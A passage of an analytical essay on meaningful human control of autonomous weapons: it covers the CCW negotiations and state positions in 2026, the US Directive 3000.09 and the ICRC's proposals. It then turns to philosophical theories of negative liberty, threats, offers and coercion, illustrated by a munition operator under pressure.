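The problem with this reply is that the verdict now depends on how many people one includes in the system. One could include a distant general who might have telephoned the operator, and with a wide enough boundary, almost every weapon has somebody who might have responded. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's requirement that responsiveness be demonstrable helps to limit whom to count. A force could stage a surrender in an exercise and see whether the operator and the munition stop the attack within 15 seconds. A general who could not have reached them in time would make no difference to the result.

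### A commander who wants an unlawful attack

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon ignores many morally important facts, but it responds to everything he wants it to. They conclude that the weapon meets both conditions for meaningful human control, so the commander controls it and is guilty of the unlawful attack. They say that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good, and that it offers no safeguard against evil controllers.

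This answers much of Wood's charge that they confuse having control with using it well. But their verdict depends on treating the commander's reasons as the relevant ones. If society's reasons count instead, including the laws he is breaking, the same weapon fails the tracking condition.

The case is even more awkward under Veluwenkamp's revision, which requires a weapon to track normative reasons. The presence of civilians is a reason against the attack whatever the commander wants, so a weapon that cannot respond to it would be outside meaningful human control even while doing exactly what he intended. Tracing could still identify him as responsible, but Wood's objection becomes stronger, because "control" now means something close to acceptable use.

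The original verdict is clearer because it lets a court say that the commander controlled the weapon and used it to commit a crime. Under that verdict, a treaty requiring only this kind of control would not prohibit his attack, so the existing rules on distinction and proportionality would still be needed to prohibit it.

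## What standard have states accepted?

The rules on distinction and proportionality apply whatever governments agree about control. In September 2026, the 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons accepted wording under which the lawful use of autonomous weapons requires "control and human judgment". The wording is not binding, and the states disagree about how much it requires. In November, they gave themselves two years to develop an international instrument but did not decide whether it will be binding.

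### The American directive

The United States Department of Defense adopted its own standard, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the directive aimed to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", including human error, coding errors, lost communications and enemy cyber attacks. The revised *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

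This requirement concerns design, so a weapon can meet it by permitting judgment, whether or not anyone exercises it. It covers commanders as well as operators, so a commander's judgment before launch may count. "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, explains that the phrase calls for people to take part more broadly in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than to control it manually.

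Other parts of the directive are more concrete. Weapons must go through realistic testing, and forces must establish training and doctrine for them. According to the Department of Defense's summary of the revision, people who authorise or operate the weapons must take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Gallego (2026), a senator from Arizona, writes in a letter to the defence secretary that the directive's procedures keep weapons within geographical limits and allow for termination.

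The armoured-vehicle munition could satisfy this policy if engineers had tested how often it confuses tractors with tanks, the force had trained its operator, and senior officials considered 15 seconds appropriate. Even without an operator, it might satisfy the policy on human judgment if those officials thought the commander's judgment before launch was enough.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that speeds up AI adoption by the military and intelligence agencies and reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements, as DefenseScoop reported in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego fears that a hurried revision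 could shorten testing or limit people's ability to exercise judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the update as pending, and the 2023 wording applies until the department replaces it.

Some senators want to define the phrase instead. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a proposal under which operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if something fails. They must also receive adequate monitoring data, and the force must keep records of how the weapon selected its targets. A munition without an operator would not meet these requirements, and one whose operator sees only a symbol on a screen might not either. The listed requirements set no minimum time for a decision, so a 15-second decision might still be allowed.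 Even so, an official would have much more to check under this proposal than under the word "appropriate".

### The Red Cross's limits

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are too unpredictable and those that target people. It wanted all others restricted to attacking objects that are military by nature, for a limited time and in a limited area, away from civilians, and under supervision that allows timely intervention.

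The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty language for part of this position. One clause would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", as well as weapons whose target profile otherwise represents people. Another would allow the remaining weapons to target only military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

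The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of unlawfully hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also worries that police forces would adopt such weapons, and that armed groups would acquire or modify them. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would protect, for example, a bus that carried soldiers in the morning but has returned to civilian use by the time a weapon finds it.

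The munition passes the ICRC's test for targets because its target profile is a vehicle, even though there are people inside. Its use is harder to reconcile with the other limits, because there are civilians on farmland at harvest time and the force would have to show that an operator can intervene in time when she has 15 seconds. These limits are easier to check before launch than "appropriate" judgment. But the distinction between people and objects does not help a tank crew who want to surrender. They still depend on the general law and on a person or a machine recognizing their white flag.

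### What the expert group agreed

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, working on a draft that its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the rolling text. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he asked delegations in 2025 whether people could exercise judgment and control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target. The December 2025 draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that the chair moved this phrase from the part on existing humanitarian law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move suggested that the phrase added something to existing law, which Türkiye later denied.

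The group adopted its final report by consensus. The official date is 4 September 2026, although the talks ran into the early hours of the next day. In den Bosch summarised the agreed elements a week later, in a speech that appears in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*:

- a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems;
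- an affirmation that international humanitarian law applies to them, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict, with a specification of how people exercise them and relevant measures;
- measures to reduce risks during a weapon's life cycle, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and anticipated effects in different circumstances;
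- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The full report is document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 in the list kept by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026).

In a session that the United Nations transcribed, In den Bosch also explained that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It includes a weapon that receives a category of target and then determines which objects to attack. If planners pick out a particular formation themselves, they have chosen a "specific group of targets", which the text treats differently. The munition therefore counts as an autonomous weapon, while missiles fired at one chosen line of tanks apparently do not. Just Security points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use. Because the group's characterisation depends on capability,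 such a restriction would not exclude them.

States removed several provisions along the way:

| Provision in an earlier draft | When it disappeared | What it could have meant for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only objects that are military by nature | Between December 2025 and July 2026 | The commander could not send it after buses carrying troops |
| Do not make or acquire weapons that nobody can use lawfully | 3 September 2026 | A state could keep an unlawful version only in small numbers, for training and countermeasures |
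| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | By the final report | Engineers would have to show how reliably it tells tanks from tractors |
| References to design and development | By the final report | The text would deal more directly with the choices its makers had made |

In den Bosch deleted the second of these himself. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames the later cuts on states, including Russia and the United States, that insisted on changing widely supported provisions. States also removed a reference to ethical considerations.

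The loss of the predictability and reliability requirements is the most serious for human control. In its August working paper, the ICRC had called the requirements on testing, predictability and reliability "essential to ensuring that human control is meaningful". The final text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. This requirement is weaker, because a commander could meet it while knowing that a munition is unreliable. Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

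### Who wanted a treaty, and who resisted

By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding treaty, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority. Austria argued that the technology was advancing too fast for more discussion without a clear aim. It also wanted legal clarity, because "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots warned of unlawful killings, algorithmic bias and weaker accountability. They wanted a time limit because they believed some states had used the convention's consensus rule to block progress.

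The United States and Russia maintained that existing law was enough, according to a March 2026 report in ThePrint. Russia explained its reasons more fully in September. It accepted that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that human control helps to ensure compliance, but it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and thought the weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It wanted each state to decide the "specific forms and methods" of control. Russia is right that the law already applies, but this does not answer Austria's argument, because letting each state decide would produce the different national approaches Austria was worried about.

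Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new obligations, and said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. It has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks, and did not want to acknowledge those rules indirectly. It also wanted to protect research and industry from demands to share source code or training data.

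In October, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations. The ICRC said 163 states supported this call, in a statement quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The convention has 128 members, so at least 35 of those states have no vote there. A single state can block a decision under the convention, but not a General Assembly resolution.

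The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). It also reports that Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of several meetings. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference agreed to "develop" a pact because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate".

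Under the resulting mandate, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. It may recommend a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. As in the group's previous mandate, states have put off the dispute over legal status, but they have now asked for an instrument rather than only elements of one.

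### Does the vagueness matter?

Vague wording made the September agreement possible. Russia and Austria could both accept it, although Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control and Austria wants to prevent that. In den Bosch acknowledged that states still disagreed. Britain's delegate, commenting on the draft of 3 September, expected lawyers and technical experts to keep working out what its principles meant. The agreement gives negotiators a common text to improve, but it is weak evidence that they share a standard.

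The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that such a phrase need not be empty, because existing humanitarian law sets a minimum for what it requires. Governments may dispute what more it requires, but they cannot interpret it to permit attacks that violate distinction, proportionality or precautions. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, similarly finds that Australia's coalition partners use three policy formulas but that the same body of law underlies all of them. The munition's commander must still take feasible steps to find out whether there are tractors in the square, whichever formula applies.

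This is good evidence that the phrase does not permit whatever a government likes. But the floor rules out only attacks that were already unlawful, and it does not settle how much of the verification a person must do. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, argues that nobody can fully discharge the duty to verify targets at the moment of activation. If so, part of the verification must take place while the munition is searching. The operator could do it in her 15 seconds, or the munition's sensors could do it without her. Whether the sensors may do it alone remains an open question.

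Türkiye in effect treats the minimum, existing humanitarian law, as the whole standard. It stated that "control and human judgment" set no legal standard beyond that law and did not require constant direct control. It also understood the text to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised earlier. On that reading, the munition could probably work without an operator if the commander had set its limits carefully enough. The ICRC wants states to add rules beyond existing law, such as the prohibition on targeting people. Crootof's argument cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides accept that existing law is the minimum.

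### Judgment and control

The word order also changed from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", according to In den Bosch's and Türkiye's descriptions of the final text. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had strongly recommended that "human" apply to both nouns. In the new order, the only noun it clearly applies to is "judgment". A government could argue that software keeping the munition inside its square provides the control, and that a person need only provide the judgment.

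"Judgment" and "control" arguably mean the same thing in practice. The American directive refers to judgment "over the use of force", which would be pointless if the person could not affect whether the weapon used force. The equivalence is plausible for the commander, who exercises both when deciding whether to launch.

An operator who has live video but a broken abort button can judge that a vehicle is a tractor but cannot stop the attack. If the button works but her screen shows only a symbol, she can stop the attack but has little basis for judging it. A text that requires both the ability to judge an attack and the ability to stop it is therefore better than one that requires only one of them, provided that the same person has both at the same time.

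Support for the word "meaningful" has also weakened. During the September session, campaigners and a German political foundation held an event whose title referred to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", according to UNODA's programme. This matters less than the loss of predictability and reliability, because states never agreed on what "meaningful" required, whereas engineers can at least test whether a weapon is reliable.

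### Pressure on the operator

The directive's policy on human judgment, the ICRC's proposals and the expert group's elements, as In den Bosch summarised them, cover what the weapon can do, what people know about it, whether they can intervene and who is responsible afterwards. They contain no rule on whether an operator must be free from pressure.

Some governments treat authority over the operator as part of human control. Armenia welcomed the September draft's reference to a responsible human chain of command and control, and Greece made a similar point. Such a chain relies partly on orders and discipline. By contrast, the philosopher Devitt proposes a control directive that requires the commander who signs it to be free from coercion, but this requirement applies to the commander rather than the operator.

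Suppose the military removes the munition's operator from her post if she aborts an attack that a later review judges valid. The American requirement is that the munition be designed to let her exercise judgment, and the penalty doesn't change the design. So the munition could meet the requirement even if she were too afraid of losing her post to abort an attack.

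## Does a threat take away a person's freedom, or only make a choice costly?

An operator who is too afraid of losing her post to abort an attack could still press the abort button. Political philosophers disagree about whether the penalty has taken away any of her freedom. This matters for control because, on one natural view, controlling people means making them less free. If that view is right and the penalty leaves the operator as free as before, the official who wrote it does not control her.

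The dispute arises within theories of negative liberty, in which freedom is the absence of obstacles imposed by other people. Isaiah Berlin, who made the term famous in a 1958 essay, compared this freedom to the number of doors open to a person. On any of these theories, a locked door reduces freedom, but it is harder to say whether a penalty for going through an open door does too.

### Freedom as the absence of prevention

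On the strictest view, held by the philosopher Hillel Steiner, other people make someone unfree to do something only if they make it physically impossible. Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, illustrates this view with a man who wants to enter his neighbour's garden. The man is unfree to enter if the neighbour builds a three-metre wall that the man cannot climb. He is free to enter if the wall is two metres high and he can climb it with a huge effort. He is also free to enter if the neighbour opens a door in the wall but credibly threatens to kill him for going through it.

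The idea that a threat leaves a person free comes from Thomas Hobbes, who defined liberty in *Leviathan* (1651) as the absence of external impediments to motion. Fear is not such an impediment, so Hobbes concluded that "Feare, and Liberty are consistent" (quoted in Garnett, 2022, *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*) and that people who obey the law out of fear were at liberty to break it. Hobbes also used "liberty" in a secondary sense to mean whatever the law leaves people to decide for themselves, and a new penalty does reduce that kind of liberty.

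Steiner applies the strict definition even to a robber who says "Your money or your life". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), he thinks the threat makes keeping the money much less desirable, but not impossible. The victim loses no freedom when the robber speaks, though he will lose an enormous amount if he refuses and the robber kills him. By the same reasoning, the operator is still free to do her job after the force announces the rule, and becomes unfree to do it only when the force removes her.

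Steiner's view sounds perverse, but he has a good reason for it. A penalty deters only people who mind it. Suppose two operators would be sent home for breaking the same rule, and one of them hopes to be. If the rule limited freedom by deterring people, only the operator who wanted to stay would be unfree, although the force would treat them identically. Theorists of negative liberty have long resisted linking freedom to desire in this way, because a slave could then become free by learning to want nothing that his master forbids.

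### Why threats and offers seem alike

Steiner's main argument compares threats with offers:

1. A threat to punish an act and an offer to reward someone for not doing it work in the same way. Each is meant to make a person who would rather do the act prefer not to.
2. How well either one works depends on how much it changes the relative appeal of the two choices, not on whether it uses a penalty or a reward.
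3. If a threat takes away the freedom to do the act, an equally powerful offer must take it away too.
4. Offers do not take away freedom.
5. Threats therefore do not take it away either.

To support the comparison, Carter argues that a driver offered $10,000 to leave a parking space empty is more likely to do so than one who would pay a $10 fine for using it. Similarly, a bonus of a year's pay for letting valid attacks proceed might influence the operator more than the prospect of a reprimand for aborting one. In "Individual Liberty" (1974–75), which Garnett quotes, Steiner concluded that neither threats nor offers amount to "a diminution of individual liberty".

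Someone could avoid the conclusion by denying step 4 and saying that generous offers make people unfree. Carter thinks this gives up the negative idea of freedom, since it makes freedom depend on how people govern themselves rather than on what others stop them from doing.

Step 3 is easier to attack because it assumes that threats can limit freedom only by changing what people prefer. A threat might limit freedom in another way that an offer does not, for instance by taking away something the person could otherwise have had. The argument still shows that a threat does not remove the freedom to do an act merely by making someone unwilling to do it, but not that a threat removes no freedom at all.

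### What the operator can no longer do

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who otherwise share Steiner's approach, agree that the operator remains free to abort. But they argue that the threat removes her freedom to abort without being penalized.

Carter observes that he could probably shoot a policeman on any one of the next three days, but probably not on all three, because the police would lock him up after the first shooting. Listing the acts he can perform one at a time would leave out this limit on his freedom. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, therefore counts combinations of acts that a person can perform together or in sequence. Someone under another's power may be free to disobey, but not free to disobey and then do whatever the punishment would prevent.

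People can be unfree to do something before anyone stops them. If a guard would seize a prisoner at the gate, the prisoner is unfree to leave even if he never tries. Similarly, if guards would turn the operator away from the control room tomorrow because she aborted an attack today, she is already unfree to both abort today and work there tomorrow. This is a strong argument against Steiner's possible answer that the operator loses nothing until the force carries out the penalty, because it uses his own test of physical prevention and doesn't depend on what she wants or fears.

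The difference shows up when one tries to measure freedom. In *How Free* (1983), Steiner asked whether a poor farmer in the Appalachians really has more liberty than an inmate of a comfortable modern prison. The measure usually credited to him is a ratio:

Freedom = free acts ÷ (free acts + unfree acts)

Kramer also measures a person's overall freedom with a fraction, though a more complicated one. He leaves out anything that nature alone makes impossible. Nobody can fly around the galaxy once, twice or any other number of times, and if each of these counted as an unfreedom, the bottom of the fraction would be infinite.

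For the operator, suppose that the force will certainly remove her if she aborts the next attack. She can abort or not, and she can keep her post or lose it, since she could always resign. This gives four combinations:

| Combination | No penalty | Removal for aborting | Officials disable the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort and keep the post | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Abort and lose the post | Open | Open | Closed |
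| Do not abort and keep the post | Open | Open | Open |
| Do not abort and lose the post | Open | Open | Open |
| Share open | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

If one counts single acts instead of combinations, the threat removes none of them, because aborting, not aborting, keeping the post and losing it are each still possible in at least one combination. Disabling the button removes the act of aborting. Carter's general rule is that violence prevents every combination that includes the act, while a threat of violence prevents only some of them.

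The penalty is less certain than the table shows, because the force removes the operator only if reviewers later judge the attack valid. Carter discounts each combination by the probability that someone would prevent it. If there is a 30% chance that the operator will lose her post for aborting, the combination of aborting and keeping the post counts as 0.7, and she has 3.7 of the 4 combinations. The more often reviewers side with operators, the less freedom the rule takes away.

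Losing a job also affects freedom outside work. Carter points out that money often determines whether other people will stop someone. An airline's staff, for example, will let a passenger board with a ticket but turn her back without one. An operator who loses her pay for aborting an attack therefore cannot both abort it and do many of the things that pay would have bought. The officials who remove her from her job do not themselves stop her from doing those things, but Carter counts the loss as partly their doing, because the airline's staff would have let her board if the officials had not removed her.

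### A small fine and a threat of death

The table is the same whether the operator is threatened with removal or with death. If the force would kill her for aborting, she could still abort or not, and the only combination closed to her would again be aborting and keeping her post. The difference appears only if the table includes more of what she could do afterwards.

Suppose there are three things she might do tomorrow: work at the console, telephone her family and go for a walk. She can do any, all or none of them, which gives eight possible days. Combined with aborting or not aborting today, this makes 16 combinations. The penalties then have different effects:

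- A $10 fine that she can easily afford closes none of the 16.
- Removal from her post closes the four in which she aborts and then works at the console, which leaves 12.
- Death closes the seven in which she aborts and then does anything at all, which leaves nine.
- Disabling the button closes all eight that include aborting, which leaves eight.

With ten possible activities, there are 2,048 combinations. The death threat leaves 1,025 of them and the disabled button leaves 1,024. The more activities we count, the closer a threat of death that is sure to be carried out comes to disabling the button, even though she is still free to press it. This result fits Carter's claim that a more severe threat of violence takes away more freedom, and it plausibly implies that the small fine takes away little.

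A weakness of the count is that it treats losing the chance to telephone her family as equal to losing the chance to go for a walk. Theorists disagree about whether to weight options by importance, and doing so would bring back the value judgments that Steiner wanted to avoid. The totals also depend on how finely one divides her day. Even losing $10 would rule out a combination of actions if the list included enough things to buy.

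Other philosophers think this approach misdescribes the death threat. They say a person is unfree to do something when the consequences for her would be so bad that the act is no longer eligible, meaning that no one could reasonably expect her to choose it. On this view, the operator facing death is unfree to abort, while the one facing a $10 fine is free to do so. This is closer to how people ordinarily speak, since few would tell the first operator that she was free to save the people in the vehicle and chose not to.

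But an operator might abort anyway and accept death, and she would then have done something she was supposedly unfree to do. The view also needs a threshold between losing $10 and dying, and losing her post could fall on either side of it, depending on her savings and how many people she supports. A large enough reward raises the same problem, since a $10 million bonus for letting an attack proceed might make aborting as hard to choose as a heavy penalty would.

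In *Liberty, Threats and Ineligibility*, Bader agrees that existing versions of the view have many problems, which he blames on their empirical notion of ineligibility, and he proposes a normative one instead. He also wants to explain a threat's effect through what the person is free or unfree to do, without treating the threat as a special kind of obstacle. A normative test might at least keep the verdict from depending on how brave an operator is. But it would also make freedom depend on moral judgments, so people who disagreed about what a soldier should have to risk would disagree about whether she was free.

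The political theorist David Miller (not the Miller who wrote about joint action by drone crews) argued in "Constraints on Freedom" (1983) that an obstacle limits someone's freedom if other people are morally responsible for it, even if it doesn't make an act impossible. Officials who knowingly make aborting punishable by a fine or by death are responsible for that penalty, so either penalty can limit freedom. But this test sets no minimum size for an obstacle. A $10 parking fine does not seem to make a driver unfree to park, though the council is plainly responsible for the fine.

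Miller's approach is more helpful with obstacles that nobody created on purpose. Suppose lightning disables the abort button and a technician who has the spare part does not bother to fit it. Steiner does not count omissions as sources of unfreedom, so on his view the operator is unable to abort, but nobody has made her unfree to abort. Miller can say that the technician made her unfree, because repairing the button was his job. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions a suggestion by Huseynli that could bring the two approaches closer. If being responsible for an obstacle only means that others can ask a person to answer for it, whether or not they then blame him, people may be responsible for every obstacle their actions cause.

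Much of the eligibility view's appeal may come from a different question, which is how freely someone acts. Carter and Garnett distinguish the freedom to do something from the freedom with which a person does it. A man who hands a mugger his wallet is free to do so, but he does not do so freely. Felix Oppenheim held that people act unfreely when they act from fear of a sanction. By that test, an operator who lets an attack proceed because she fears a fine acts unfreely, and so does one who fears death. Serena Olsaretti's test is whether a person acts because she has no acceptable alternative. This would excuse the operator facing death but probably not the one facing a fine.

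Carter and Kramer's count best describes what a threat does to a person's options, because it separates mild threats from deadly ones without a threshold and does not depend on anyone's courage. It does not measure how freely the person acts, which the other two tests are meant to measure.

### Does controlling people mean making them less free?

There are several reasons to doubt that controlling a person simply means reducing her freedom. If it did, Steiner's theory would imply that an official who threatens to remove the operator does not control her, while an official who disables her button does. Carter and Kramer's theory would imply that the threat gives the official some control, though less than disabling the button would.

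Suppose the official is bluffing: he announces the rule but would never enforce it. The operator believes him and stops aborting attacks. He has changed what she does, but all four combinations remain open to her, including aborting and keeping her post. Now suppose the force has firmly decided to remove operators who abort valid attacks but has told nobody. She has lost that combination, because her freedom depends on what officials would do, not on what they announce. But the secret rule doesn't influence her, and she aborts attacks exactly as she did before.

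Carter accepts that a successful bluff gives someone power over a person without making that person unfree. He thinks such cases matter little in politics, because rulers who never carry out their threats cannot keep many people obedient for long. This is plausible for a military force, where operators would notice that colleagues had aborted valid attacks and kept their posts. It is less convincing when nobody dares to test the threat. Garnett imagines that A puts a chip in B's heart that can kill him at the press of a button, and uses it to make him obey. After five years the chip fails, but neither of them knows, and B goes on obeying for another five. A's hold over B stays the same even though B's options changed completely when the chip failed.

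Threats against other people raise a similar difficulty. If the force would punish the operator's brother for her aborts, she might never abort again, even though she could do so and keep her post. Carter replies that legal systems rarely punish third parties, partly because the resentment this causes would make such power unstable. But the rarity of such punishment does not show that an operator threatened with it is under any less pressure.

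The difference between influence and loss of freedom is even clearer with offers. Before the force promises a bonus for letting valid attacks proceed, the operator can abort or not abort, but she can't have the bonus either way. Two of the four combinations are open to her. The promise opens a third, in which she lets the attack proceed and takes the money. She now has more freedom, but she may also be much less likely to abort. If the force has gained control over her by paying her, it isn't because she has become less free.

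People can also lose freedom without coming under anyone's control. In another of Carter's examples, the Australian government fences off the outback, which makes it impossible for a resident of Milan to go there. She is less free, but if she had no plans to visit, the fence hasn't changed any of her decisions. Carter follows the Italian political scientist Mario Stoppino, who thought that power over people works through their will. A gunman who orders someone out of a room exercises power over him, while a man who pushes him out uses only force. On this definition, an official who disables the abort button does not exercise power over the operator. This is an unusual use of the word, since most people would say that a jailer has power over his prisoners. But it identifies a real difference, because an official who threatens the operator still depends on her decision, and one who disables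 the button does not.

Garnett concludes that negative liberty has two parts: other people do not block a person's options, and they do not subject that person to their will. He supports this with a case in which A secretly uses a chip in B's brain to change what B wants. Suppose B was 99% likely to choose one option and the chip makes him 99% likely to choose another. A has taken over B's choices but has not removed an option, since B could still choose the first one, just as a very honest person could still tell a lie.

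Anyone who thinks that B is still under A's control after the heart chip fails will find his conclusion hard to reject. But it does not yet explain what it means to be subject to another person's will. Changing someone's decision cannot be enough, because a military lawyer who convinces the operator that a target is unlawful also changes her decision, and nobody would say that he has subjected her to his will.

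## When does a threat or an offer put one person's act under another's control?

A lawyer can change what an operator does by convincing her that a target is unlawful, and a commander can do so by threatening to remove her from her post. The lawyer only points out a reason that already existed, while the commander creates one and could have attached the penalty to whichever choice he disliked. This gives him a power over her that the lawyer lacks. Whether that power amounts to control over her act depends on what he can do to her, how she responds, and what options she has left.

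Suppose he makes two proposals to the operator of the armoured-vehicle munition:

- "Abort wrongly and lose your post." A later review decides whether the attack was valid.
- "Complete the mission and gain promotion."

The risk of losing her post and the prospect of promotion both give her a reason to let attacks proceed. The first sounds like a threat and the second like an offer, but it is hard to say what the difference is, or whether it matters for control.

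### Unfree but not controlled

Oppenheim (1955), in *Interpersonal Freedom and Freedom of Action*, wanted definitions of freedom that political scientists could test by observation. On his definition, A makes B unfree to do something if A would restrain B from doing it or punish B for having done it. This is wider than Steiner's view that only prevention removes freedom. By Oppenheim's definition, a commander who would punish the operator for aborting a valid attack has made her unfree to abort it. Oppenheim compares unfreedom to solubility, which a substance has even while it is dry. Likewise, the operator is unfree to abort even when she doesn't want to.

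According to *Interpersonal Freedom and Freedom of Action*, a person can make someone unfree without controlling their behaviour, or control it without making them unfree. If a commander disables an operator's abort button, he prevents her from aborting and so determines what she does. If he instead punishes her for aborting, she was unfree to abort but did so anyway, so he did not control that act. Punishment therefore helps him control an act only if the prospect of it influences her beforehand. A bluff or a bonus can also influence her, but without making her unfree.

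Robert Nozick separated coercion from unfreedom in a similar way, according to *Coercion* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course. He thought a bluff can coerce someone. He also thought that if the police would catch a man who robbed a bank, and he doesn't know this, he is unfree to rob it although nobody is coercing him.

### Nozick's conditions for coercion

Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" set the terms for most of the later debate. He started from a definition by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, then amended it to deal with awkward cases. In his final version, the commander coerces the operator into not aborting if and only if:

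1. He threatens to bring about some consequence if she aborts, or to have someone else bring it about, and he knows that he is threatening this.
2. The consequence makes aborting a substantially less attractive choice.
3. Part of his reason for deciding on the consequence is that it makes aborting worse in her eyes.
4. She does not abort.
5. Part of her reason for not aborting is to avoid the consequence or make it less likely.
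6. She knows that he has threatened her.
7. She believes that aborting and suffering the consequence would leave her worse off than doing neither, and he believes that she believes this.

Several of these conditions exclude cases that only resemble coercion. Suppose a gunman shouts "One more step, and you are dead!" and his listener stops because he takes this as a warning about a loose rock overhead. The gunman has not coerced him, because the listener does not know that anyone has threatened him. It is also not coercion if the listener understands the threat but obeys only because he would hate to upset the gunman. In another case, someone tells a talkative companion that he will turn off his hearing aid if he hears another word. If the companion falls silent because speaking would be pointless, he has not been coerced, because speaking would not have left him any worse off.

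The condition about the commander's motive is harder to apply in an armed force. If a teacher tells a lazy student that he will fail, hoping to make him work, but would fail him for poor work anyway, Nozick counts this as a warning. The commander might remove operators who abort valid attacks because he thinks they are bad at the job, and would do so even if the prospect deterred nobody. By Nozick's reasoning, he would be warning the operator, not threatening her. The handout notes that critics may find this distinction unstable when someone makes the announcement to influence behaviour. The distinction also seems unimportant for control. If the commander announces his policy to discourage aborts and the operator stops aborting, he has got what he wanted, whatever his reason for the removals.

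Nozick also counts a threat as coercion only if it works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, most philosophers seem to agree, but whether a threat works may depend only on the threatened person's mood. For control over a particular act, it makes sense to require success, because the commander does not control an abort the operator carries out in defiance of him. But if his threat works on Monday only because she is tired, and would have failed on Tuesday, he does not have much control even on Monday.

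### Worse than what?

In both threats and offers, one person proposes to do something if, and only if, another person does something. Philosophers tell them apart by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, meaning how things would stand without the proposal. A robber proposes to hurt a passer-by if she keeps her valuables. Normally she could keep them and stay unhurt, so he is threatening her. A salesman proposes to give a customer a holiday only if she pays. Normally she would not get a free holiday, so he is making an offer.

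The commander's proposals seem equally easy to classify. His proposal to remove the operator is a threat if operators normally keep their posts after an honest mistake, because removal would leave her worse off than normal. His proposal to promote her is an offer if operators are not normally promoted for one mission, because she would be no worse off than normal without the promotion.

Nozick distinguishes threats from offers by comparing them with the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which could mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his best-known example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to spare him the beating if he performs a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating him at all. Nozick uses whichever of the two baselines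 the recipient would prefer, so he counts the proposal as a threat.

The same words can therefore be an offer in one force and a threat in another. Suppose operators have always been promoted after two years' service, and the commander now tells one of them that she will be promoted only if she completes the mission. He is threatening to withhold something she had every reason to expect. Nozick has a similar case, in which a drug dealer refuses to supply a regular customer unless he beats someone up. The handout questions whether this is a threat, since a baker who raises his prices is only making his customers a worse offer. *Coercion* (2026), a companion handout on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, reports that Frankfurt made much the same objection.

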